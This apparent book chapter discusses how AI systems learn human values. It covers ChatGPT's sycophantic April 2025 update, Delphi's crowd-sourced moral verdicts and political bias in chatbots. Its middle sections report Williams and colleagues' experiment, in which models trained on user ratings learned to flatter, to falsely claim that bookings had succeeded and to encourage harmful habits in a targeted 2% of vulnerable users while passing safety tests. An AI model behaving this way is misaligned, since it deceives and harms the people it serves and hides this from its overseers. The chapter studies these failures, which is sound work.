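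Even by xAI's account, users were only part of the cause, because xAI had instructed Grok to match their tone. The company's instructions could also change Grok's opinions without any influence from users. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on 8 July Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". By 11 July, under new instructions, it said there were only two. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions.

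Grok's failure is weak evidence against learning values from users because, if xAI's explanation is correct, the model learned nothing lasting from anyone on X that day. The incident still shows how easily a chatbot can adopt the values of the people around it, and why a developer shouldn't treat agreement with the current conversation as a substitute for learning what people value.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

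OpenAI, by contrast, trained on its users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, in that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of truth or their interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

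OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. They reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules (the Model Spec) and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

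A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose the mother asks ChatGPT whether she was right to read her son's messages. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6. On the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the total, the two scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w*

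flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

When *w* is 0.10, the honest answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.63, but when *w* is 0.30 it scores lower, 0.65 to 0.69. The two answers tie at 0.25, where the main signal still has three times the weight of user ratings. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own, but they show how a fairly small weight on user ratings can decide the outcome when users strongly prefer one answer and the main signal rates the two nearly the same.

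Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. Those users seemed to like it. But the A/B tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because they partly measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model to earn.

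Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured it. The company chose to go with users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

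The public that had rewarded flattery with a thumbs up also helped to expose it. OpenAI's monitoring over that weekend included user feedback, and the company thanked people who had spoken up about the problem. It would therefore be too simple to call users a bad source of values. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss how reactions change over time, since a person pleased by one compliment may be annoyed by the twentieth.

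OpenAI had also pooled users' ratings, so a person who hated flattery got more of it because other people had liked it. The incident is clearer evidence against relying on ratings given in the moment than against learning from an individual.

OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified ChatGPT's sycophancy, but it published no experiment in which only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal changed. It also thought memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

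OpenAI's promised remedies drew on both individual users and collected opinion. The company planned more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's personality, and it was exploring "democratic feedback" to shape the default behaviour. It also committed to blocking a release because of bad behaviour even if A/B tests look good. That lets staff who know the written rules overrule users' ratings, which they could not do in April.

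Chatbots tended to agree with users well before this update. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, and the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2. The models are now old, and agreement isn't always flattery, since a chatbot that accepts a user's concern about climate change may be right. The study doesn't show whether the tendency came from training on human ratings or from the text the models learned to imitate.

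### Training on simulated thumbs

An experiment from the year before the ChatGPT incident isolates the effect of user ratings better than OpenAI's account can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, to please simulated users. They repeated four steps:

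1. The model held short conversations with users whose situations another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. They trained the model to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely, then started again with the new model.

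They did this in four settings, using about 128,000 opening situations in all. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get a good rating by behaving harmfully.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encouraged the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, hotel or table, when the booking tool has failed | Claimed that the booking had worked, or discouraged the user from making it |
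| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the bad consequences |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

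Real therapy clients would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers made the therapy setting more realistic. They gave each simulated user a short profile, much like the notes in a chatbot's memory. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, and their profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. It still learned to distinguish the two groups when the profiles did not describe the 2% as gullible.

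Simple arithmetic explains why such a small group matters. Suppose gameable users rate good advice 5 and harmful encouragement 9, while everyone else rates good advice 8 and encouragement 2. The average ratings are then:

- good advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94
- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- encouragement for the gameable 2% only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

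A model that can't tell users apart gets its highest ratings by giving good advice, but one that can tell them apart can raise its average slightly by harming the vulnerable users, without lowering its ratings from the rest. The developer would see the average rating rise by 0.08 and have no reason to worry. The ratings in this example are invented, but the same incentive exists in any system that scores higher by treating susceptible people worse.

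### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it made the models look safer on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have been falsely reassured.

The other safeguard used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped, but in the therapy and politics settings the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really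 wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such discouragement may never look suspicious to anyone, whereas a traveller would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

The public tests also missed much of the harm when the researchers added no safety data. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. General tests rarely include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Reading the models' written reasoning gave little protection either, since the models nearly always justified harmful replies there as good for the user.

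### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users can show what training does when some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people do so. Williams and colleagues built in the vulnerability by telling the simulator how gameable users would respond. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice setting the simulated users had a good experience after making the harmful choice. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic, and they present the work as a demonstration of what can happen, not an estimate of how often it does. The result for 2% of users applies only to the therapy setting.

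The conversations were also short, with only one or two replies from the model. Real users may come back the next week, regret what they did and tell their friends. Their later reactions could correct the training, but returning could also give the chatbot more time to influence them. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

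Testing this on people would be hard to justify because it would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage addicts. As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. ChatGPT's update later showed that real users could approve of a model that was worse, although OpenAI reported no targeting of vulnerable people like that in the simulation.

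A model trained on collected opinion can also fool the paid annotators who supply it, but it usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge its answer, so it learns tricks that work on annotators in general. A model with information about its user can learn which trick works on her. The notes that help a chatbot serve the mother better also help it detect that she is frightened and tends to follow advice.

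### Learning from users' corrections

The best evidence on the other side comes from Meta. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotators judge isolated answers in an artificial situation, while real users know what they were trying to do. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), learns mostly from what people write when an answer disappoints them, because these replies contain far more information than a thumbs down.

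Researchers had GPT-4o sort the users' messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried the same task again and gave some feedback. One user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay, for example, complained about its length. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were retries with feedback.

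The 26.5% figure may be somewhat high. One of the researchers' examples of a retry is a user who first asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there saw it, which could just as well be a new question. Still, even half that figure would provide a lot of free feedback.

RLHI uses the conversations in two ways. In the first, called user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer using the user's next message, and training favours the revision over the original. The second, called user-based rewards, is for requests the user didn't follow up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

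Both methods also use a persona, a summary of up to five points about how a user likes the assistant to respond, which a language model writes from her past messages. For a conversation *x*, a persona *p*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training tries to increase

log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*)) − log(π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*))])

π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is its value before training. σ is the same S-shaped curve that converts a difference in reward into the probability of an annotator's choice, and β sets how sharply the training separates the two answers. The model improves its score by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Because *p* appears in every term, the model can learn to answer the same question briefly for one user and at length for another.

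The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the later conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier messages and judged whether the new answer or ChatGPT's original one suited that user better. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which o3 chose the new answer.

| Model | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
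| Llama before training | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Trained with general rewards, no persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| User-guided rewrites, with the persona supplied when answering | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |

Ten human judges each compared 50 answers. They preferred one RLHI model to the original Llama 73% of the time and the other 74% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on those comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

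These gains count against any proposal to ignore users and rely only on collected opinion. They also depended on having many users. A model trained on a similar amount of data from only 10 people did worse than one trained on conversations from 1,268 people. Even a method designed to serve individuals works better when it can learn from many people how individuals differ.

### Style, and the judges behind the users

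The preferences that RLHI learned were mostly about style. In a sample of 5,000 users, the researchers looked at the dimensions that the personas mentioned most often:

- 60% of users preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners.
- 50% wanted detailed answers and 36% wanted concise ones.
- 85% preferred a serious tone and 5% a casual one.
- 77% preferred a clear structure and 9% a looser, conversational style.

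A chatbot can learn all this about the mother without learning whether she thinks a fifteen-year-old has a right to privacy. She should have nearly the final say on style, because it affects hardly anyone else. The study doesn't show that the same method would learn her moral views correctly, or that a chatbot should act on them if it did. None of its tests measured flattery or manipulation, so it doesn't address the worry Williams and colleagues raised.

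RLHI also relied heavily on judgments that didn't come from the users. Its reward model was an existing general one, Athene-RM-8B, which the researchers supplied with each user's persona. In the table above, training with user-based rewards improved the overall result by 18.8 points, and training with general rewards and no persona improved it by 15.4. The persona made more difference to personalisation, where it added 8.3 points.

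The filters mattered even more. The researchers threw out any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original answer, along with pairs that failed other quality checks. User-guided rewrites improved the result on the WildChat test by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it.

A language model and ten strangers, not the users themselves, judged the results by deciding what each user would have liked. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so the training data did not contain the answers that users had complained about. A complaint that an essay was too short could end up next to an essay of a different length from the one the user had read.

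Suppose the mother receives a careful answer about trust and replies, "Stop lecturing me and tell me how to get into his phone." Meta's RLHI would probably count her message as a retry with feedback and ask the model to rewrite its answer. But she can correct the chatbot only within limits she didn't set, because the rewriting instructions require the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", and the reward model could then reject the new answer.

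Those limits could protect her son, but they could also filter out the preferences of a user who is merely unusual. Jin and colleagues count both harmful feedback and signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise that filtering has to deal with. A father who wants every answer as a dialogue between two recurring characters harms nobody, and the reward model may accept his request because of his persona. If it doesn't, the filter will discard his preference along with the harmful ones.

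## Delphi, a model trained on crowd judgments of everyday conduct

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a model that reads a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict. It returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Meta's method learned from users and relied on other people's judgments to filter what they taught, but Delphi does not learn morals from its users. It is close to the approval model Drexler had proposed two years earlier, and researchers have since used it much as he had in mind, to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions.

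In an earlier paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed teaching AI values through fiction. In their example, a robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. Stealing it would be quickest, but the robot is rewarded for acting like the characters in stories about pharmacies, who wait in line and pay. Stories mostly show conduct and leave readers to infer the author's judgment of it, whereas Delphi's training data includes the judgment explicitly.

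*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) traces Delphi's approach to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he suggested putting many moral cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgments, so that one person's quirks would drop out. Rawls never tried it, but the paper argues that crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it feasible. It gives two reasons for starting from examples instead of rules. AI systems struggled to apply abstract rules to messy cases, such as a lie that spares someone's feelings. Society also hadn't agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who wrote the rules would be imposing their own. The first reason is weaker now that Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, but society still hasn't agreed on those principles.

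### Where the judgments came from

The researchers assembled Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets and reported that it contained 1.7 million judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), gives the size of each part.

| Dataset | Examples | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
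| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, with labels for offensive or stereotyped content |
| ETHICS (common-sense part) | 21,000 | Verdicts on short, clear-cut scenarios |

A fifth dataset, Scruples, also went into training, but the main results leave it out.

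Many of the situations began as Reddit posts. Talat and colleagues (2021) found in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that every source drew at least partly on the site. One forum, "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong, supplied all or much of Scruples, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. The last two make up about 97% of the Norm Bank, so people in the middle of a dispute had a large part in choosing its subjects.

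Most of the verdicts came from paid crowd workers rather than the strangers on the forum. These workers, who were mainly educated, white Americans, wrote the rules of thumb and the stories. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to them and could report only the demographic details published in the earlier papers.

The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many separate judgments people made. A program turned rules into their opposites, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi learned to reject. This step and similar ones yielded about 478,000 statements. The researchers created roughly 1.2 million more examples by combining actions with different amounts of context and by rephrasing some as questions. They also varied punctuation and capitalization. These changes help a model handle different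 wordings but add no new opinions.

### What happened to disagreement

The Norm Bank's labels come unchanged from the older datasets. Each description of conduct is labelled good, bad or discretionary. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual, as with wearing a green jumper. The Norm Bank has no label for contested acts, such as reading a fifteen-year-old's messages.

When the researchers collected new labels for a test of difficult cases, they asked five people and took the majority verdict, which doesn't show how many disagreed. They did, however, separately report the cases where all five agreed.

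### How accurate Delphi was

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 examples kept out of its training. Three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and a majority accepted 92.8% of the answers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. Without examples, the later GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. The researchers conclude that general training isn't enough and that developers need to teach AI systems from "moral textbooks".

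Their own results make that conclusion less secure. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points. They can hardly have taught it morality from scratch, and probably showed it what kind of answer the test counted as correct. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, or about 1,700 examples, compared with 93.2% after training on all of it. It started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which researchers had already trained further on common-sense questions. That model therefore either already had much of what the test measures or could learn it very easily. Delphi had also trained on more than a million examples of the Norm Bank's conventions, which GPT-4 had to guess.

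A high score also doesn't show which moral principles a model has learned. Fraser and colleagues (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that killing four people is worse than killing one on most moral theories. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, could still accept killing the one, while a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, would reject both. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring goals from behaviour also applies here, because the same verdicts can fit several sets of values.

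### Changes of context

Delphi did best when a small detail changed whether an act was wrong. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It also rated ignoring a call from the boss during working hours as wrong, unless the person was in a meeting.

The researchers wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context to test this systematically. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1 points higher than GPT-3's. Whenever they added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's verdicts. It also matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

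Detailed training examples seem to have mattered more than quantity. In one experiment, the researchers trained one version on bare actions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included fuller descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second version had a seventh as much training data but was 89.7% accurate, compared with 87.1% for the first. This somewhat supports Drexler's preference for a broad record of human opinion.

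### What the public found

Delphi's public website received more than four million queries. Visitors soon got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocide judgments. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute added a disclaimer within days. Visitors later had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

Some failures were only silly. Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million "okay", and $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* notes that it judged becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Other failures reflected who had supplied the data. Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it unclean and offensive.

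Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' view that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. That case is easy, but it is harder to say what the correct output would be for stealing money to feed hungry children, since people who respect the law might forgive it. On such a question, a "mistake" may just be a verdict that the researchers' favoured group of judges wouldn't give.

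For a more systematic check, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a claim about whether people can exercise a right in practice, which poor people often can't, so some of the rejections may reflect that reading rather than prejudice.

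The researchers then made training data from 78,131 of the public's queries, many of them about gender, race or other identities. They paid at least three annotators to correct Delphi's answer to each, so the public had no say in the corrections. The new version, Delphi+, rejected 0.7% of the statements about existing rights and 0.1% of those about what ought to be. Drexler had proposed something similar, inviting the public to try to fool an approval model.

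### When a description sounds like advice

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive model, which predicts how people would judge an act without claiming that the judgment is correct. Talat and colleagues object that such descriptions become prescriptions in practice. A visitor who asks about driving to the airport without a licence gets the answer "you shouldn't", and the wording doesn't show that this is a prediction of what some American crowd workers would think.

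*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) distinguishes how common an act is from whether people approve of it. Cheating, for example, is common, but most people condemn it. Delphi's outputs blur this distinction because they include "it's normal" and "it's expected" alongside "it's wrong". Jiang and colleagues accept some of this blurring deliberately, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions.

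The other gap is between what people approve of and what is right. More data about approval can't close it because, as Gabriel said of people's choices, a great many people can be mistaken. If a developer uses Delphi's verdicts to control an agent, the agent will still act on them as if they were correct.

Talat and colleagues also object that a single verdict hides disagreement. If Delphi's output for the mother's question were "it's wrong", she couldn't tell whether nearly everyone agreed or just over half did. Near-universal disapproval might make her reconsider, while a narrow majority would suggest that the decision depends on her own family.

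Olson and Forbus's program, which learns norms from sentences people teach it, shows one way to keep doubt visible. It attaches two numbers to a claim: the evidence for it, and the evidence that doesn't contradict it. Suppose one parent's testimony puts 0.6 on "reading the messages is forbidden" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Another's puts 0.5 on "it's optional" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The two contradict each other to the extent of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The program removes that part and rescales what remains:

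support for "forbidden" = (0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.43

support for "optional" = (0.4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.29

"Forbidden" therefore gets a range from 0.43 to 0.71, where the upper figure is 1 minus the support for "optional". If nobody had said anything, the range would be 0 to 1, so the program can distinguish a lack of evidence from mixed evidence. However, its formula still discards the contradiction between the two parents.

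### The researchers' reply

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions, and that they published the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They argue that scientists who write rules exercise even more discretion than scientists who collect examples, and that refusing to teach machines about morality isn't neutral, because companies already use AI to screen job applicants. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have much in common.

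The point about discretion is fair but applies only partly to Delphi. The researchers chose Social Bias Frames to reduce racism and sexism, a sensible choice that depended on their own values. They acknowledge that some such choices were inevitable. They have also become more careful about whose morality Delphi predicts. At the start of the first paper they describe predictions about "people's ethical judgments", but in the summary of the journal version they specify "the moral judgements of US participants".

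Disclaimers are a weaker defence, because they don't change how an answer sounds. Starting each verdict with "most of the people we asked thought" would have answered more of the objection.

As for shared prejudice, Jiang and colleagues borrow Rawls's later view that moral theory should "work from both ends", with general principles correcting common opinion and common opinion correcting the principles. Their experimental system, Delphi-Hybrid, adds ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. For each query the system gathers Delphi's verdicts on the whole act, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, together with judgments from the rules. It then decides which of them to keep by maximising

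Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ, where *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *w*ᵢ is that judgment's weight. The second sum covers pairs of judgments that contradict each other, and *x*ᵢⱼ adds a point whenever the system drops at least one of the pair. Delphi's judgment of the whole act has a weight of 3, and each judgment from a rule has a weight of 1. The final answer is the majority view among the judgments the system keeps.

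Suppose Delphi approves of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", and four rule-based judgments contradict it. Delphi's verdict is worth 3 points, and each rule-based judgment and each resolved contradiction is worth 1. Keeping all the judgments scores 3 + 4 = 7, while dropping Delphi's verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the verdict is dropped. With only two contradicting judgments, keeping everything would score 5 and dropping the verdict would score 4, so it would stay.

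The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on hostile queries from the website and 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples. That loss is small compared with the benefit of not endorsing genocide. But somebody had to choose Gert's principles and set the weights, which brings back the discretion that the examples were meant to reduce.

### Several values in place of one verdict

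*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of Delphi's makers, deals more directly with the problem of the single verdict. It introduces Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties bearing on a situation and marks whether each supports the act, opposes it or could go either way. For example, honesty counts against lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being counts in favour. When one person typed "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times", Kaleido listed courtesy and harmony as opposing the honking, and safety and a "duty to express displeasure" as supporting it.

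For the mother, such a list might include her duty to protect her son, his right to privacy and the trust between them. She would still have to decide, but she would see her son's side, which her own choices and ratings leave out.

The situations again came from the public, through 1.3 million queries to Delphi that the researchers filtered to 31,000. They limited toxic and sexually explicit queries to 5% of the total. GPT-4, not people, wrote the values, producing about 218,000 of them, or roughly seven per situation. The researchers then trained Kaleido on the resulting dataset. The collected opinion in it is therefore second-hand, because it came through GPT-4 and was shaped by whatever OpenAI had rewarded that model for saying.

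Sorensen and colleagues checked whether people accepted the values, rights and duties GPT-4 had produced. In a sample, all three annotators rated 91% of them as good. Annotators suggested a missing one only 0.35% of the time, though it is hard to notice what a plausible list leaves out. The researchers also recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds, making an effort to reach marginalised groups, and collected 31,000 responses about 683 values in 100 situations. Participants marked whether they agreed with each value and whether a perspective was missing. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups.

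That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the groups hold the same morality. A test can miss real differences, and this one asked about the easier part of the problem. A strict father and a privacy campaigner could agree that safety and trust are relevant to the mother's question, then give opposite advice because they weigh them differently. Kaleido can show them what they disagree about, but an AI system that has to act still needs a rule for choosing whose advice to follow.

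### What general models have done since

General language models came to do much of this work, although nobody built them for it. GPT-4 scored 79.5% on Delphi's test without any examples from the Norm Bank, and crowd workers approved of most of the values it wrote for Kaleido. But when workers compared GPT-4's lists with those from Kaleido, a specialised model, they preferred the three largest versions of Kaleido for accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

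In a more recent study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may do better.

Delphi was tested on predicting a verdict, while GPT-4o was tested on whether readers thought its advice was good. Fluent writing helps with the second task, whatever the quality of the underlying judgment. The readers also weren't facing the dilemmas themselves. Two months after the study appeared, OpenAI's sycophantic update to the same model also got good ratings.

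## Web text and whose views a language model absorbs

GPT-4o probably learned much of its well-rated moral advice in pretraining, since web text is full of moral opinions. But the web records what people publish, which can differ greatly from what they think. Nobody picked the writers to represent a population, and a person who posts a hundred comments counts a hundred times.

### From opinions to training text

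Suppose 1,000 parents have a view on reading a teenager's messages. Most of them, 950, write one comment a year about it, and 60% of these parents think a parent should ask first. The other 50 write 100 comments each, and only 20% of them think so. If group *i* has *n*ᵢ people who each write *c*ᵢ comments, and a fraction *p*ᵢ of them hold a view, that view's share of the text is

Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

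In this invented example, 58% of the parents favour asking first, but only 26% of the comments do, because 50 people wrote 84% of them. On another subject, the frequent posters might agree with everyone else. Here, though, a model could learn to predict the comments perfectly and still be wrong about what the parents think.

Developers then decide which pages to keep. One method is to train a small classifier on text they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles and books, and discard web pages that don't resemble that text. People with more education, or with an editor, are more likely to write in this style, and they also tend to be better off. Suppose charities and newspapers wrote 10% of the pages about teenagers' phones and parents on forums wrote the rest. If the classifier keeps 80% of the professional pages and 20% of the forum posts, the professionals' share rises from 10% to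 31%. The classifier will probably discard an angry, badly punctuated post from a parent who works nights, even if the argument in it is good.

Cost matters too, because developers collect what they can easily get. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that traditional publishers are making their work harder to access, while governments have long given theirs away. State-owned news outlets often have no paywall, perhaps because they haven't faced the same financial pressure as commercial newspapers.

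### How models compare with populations

The World Values Survey asks people in more than 100 countries about their values and attitudes, so researchers can compare a model's answers with a population's. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, The Economist put the survey's questions to 25 leading models in 2026 and plotted the answers on a map that researchers use for countries. One axis measures openness to individual rights and diversity, and the other measures attachment to traditional and religious values.

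Almost all the models came out as progressive and secular, some more so than Sweden. They generally supported civil rights, environmental protection and secular values more strongly than the average person in most of the countries. The models came from developers in the United States, France and China, including OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested six models on political questions designed by researchers. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, each model had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation switched off, and a reporter judged whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer, with model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

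| Model | Left-leaning only | Both | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 23 | 7 |
| Gab Arya | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 93 | 0 |

These percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, in which case the gap between Claude and Grok in the first column would be a single answer. The 30-word limit also leaves little room for two sides and may have led some models to choose one. Grok gave both sides less often than Claude did, although Mediaite groups it with Gemini as the most balanced. Grok's one-sided answers were more evenly divided between left and right.

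The test mostly compares models with political labels, not with people. One exception is the death penalty. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against it, although Gallup's polls have found for decades that most Americans support it. The Decoder also warns that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so an even score wouldn't necessarily be the most accurate.

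Web text can't explain all of this. The Decoder thinks Grok probably learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their output. If the other companies' data overlaps as much, much of the difference between 7% for Gemini and 80% for GPT-5.5 must come from what the companies did after training on it. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matches Musk's public stance, and The Decoder suspects a deliberate intervention.

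The models' values also resemble those of some countries more than others. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites research that compared GPT models' answers to a questionnaire on moral values with those of people from dozens of countries. The models answered more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. The paper itself concludes that American values persist in Chinese models. A mother in a country where parents routinely read their children's messages might therefore get advice that gives more weight to her son's privacy than her neighbours would, whichever company made the chatbot.

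### Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

Talkie was the one notable exception in The Economist's test, giving much more conservative answers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

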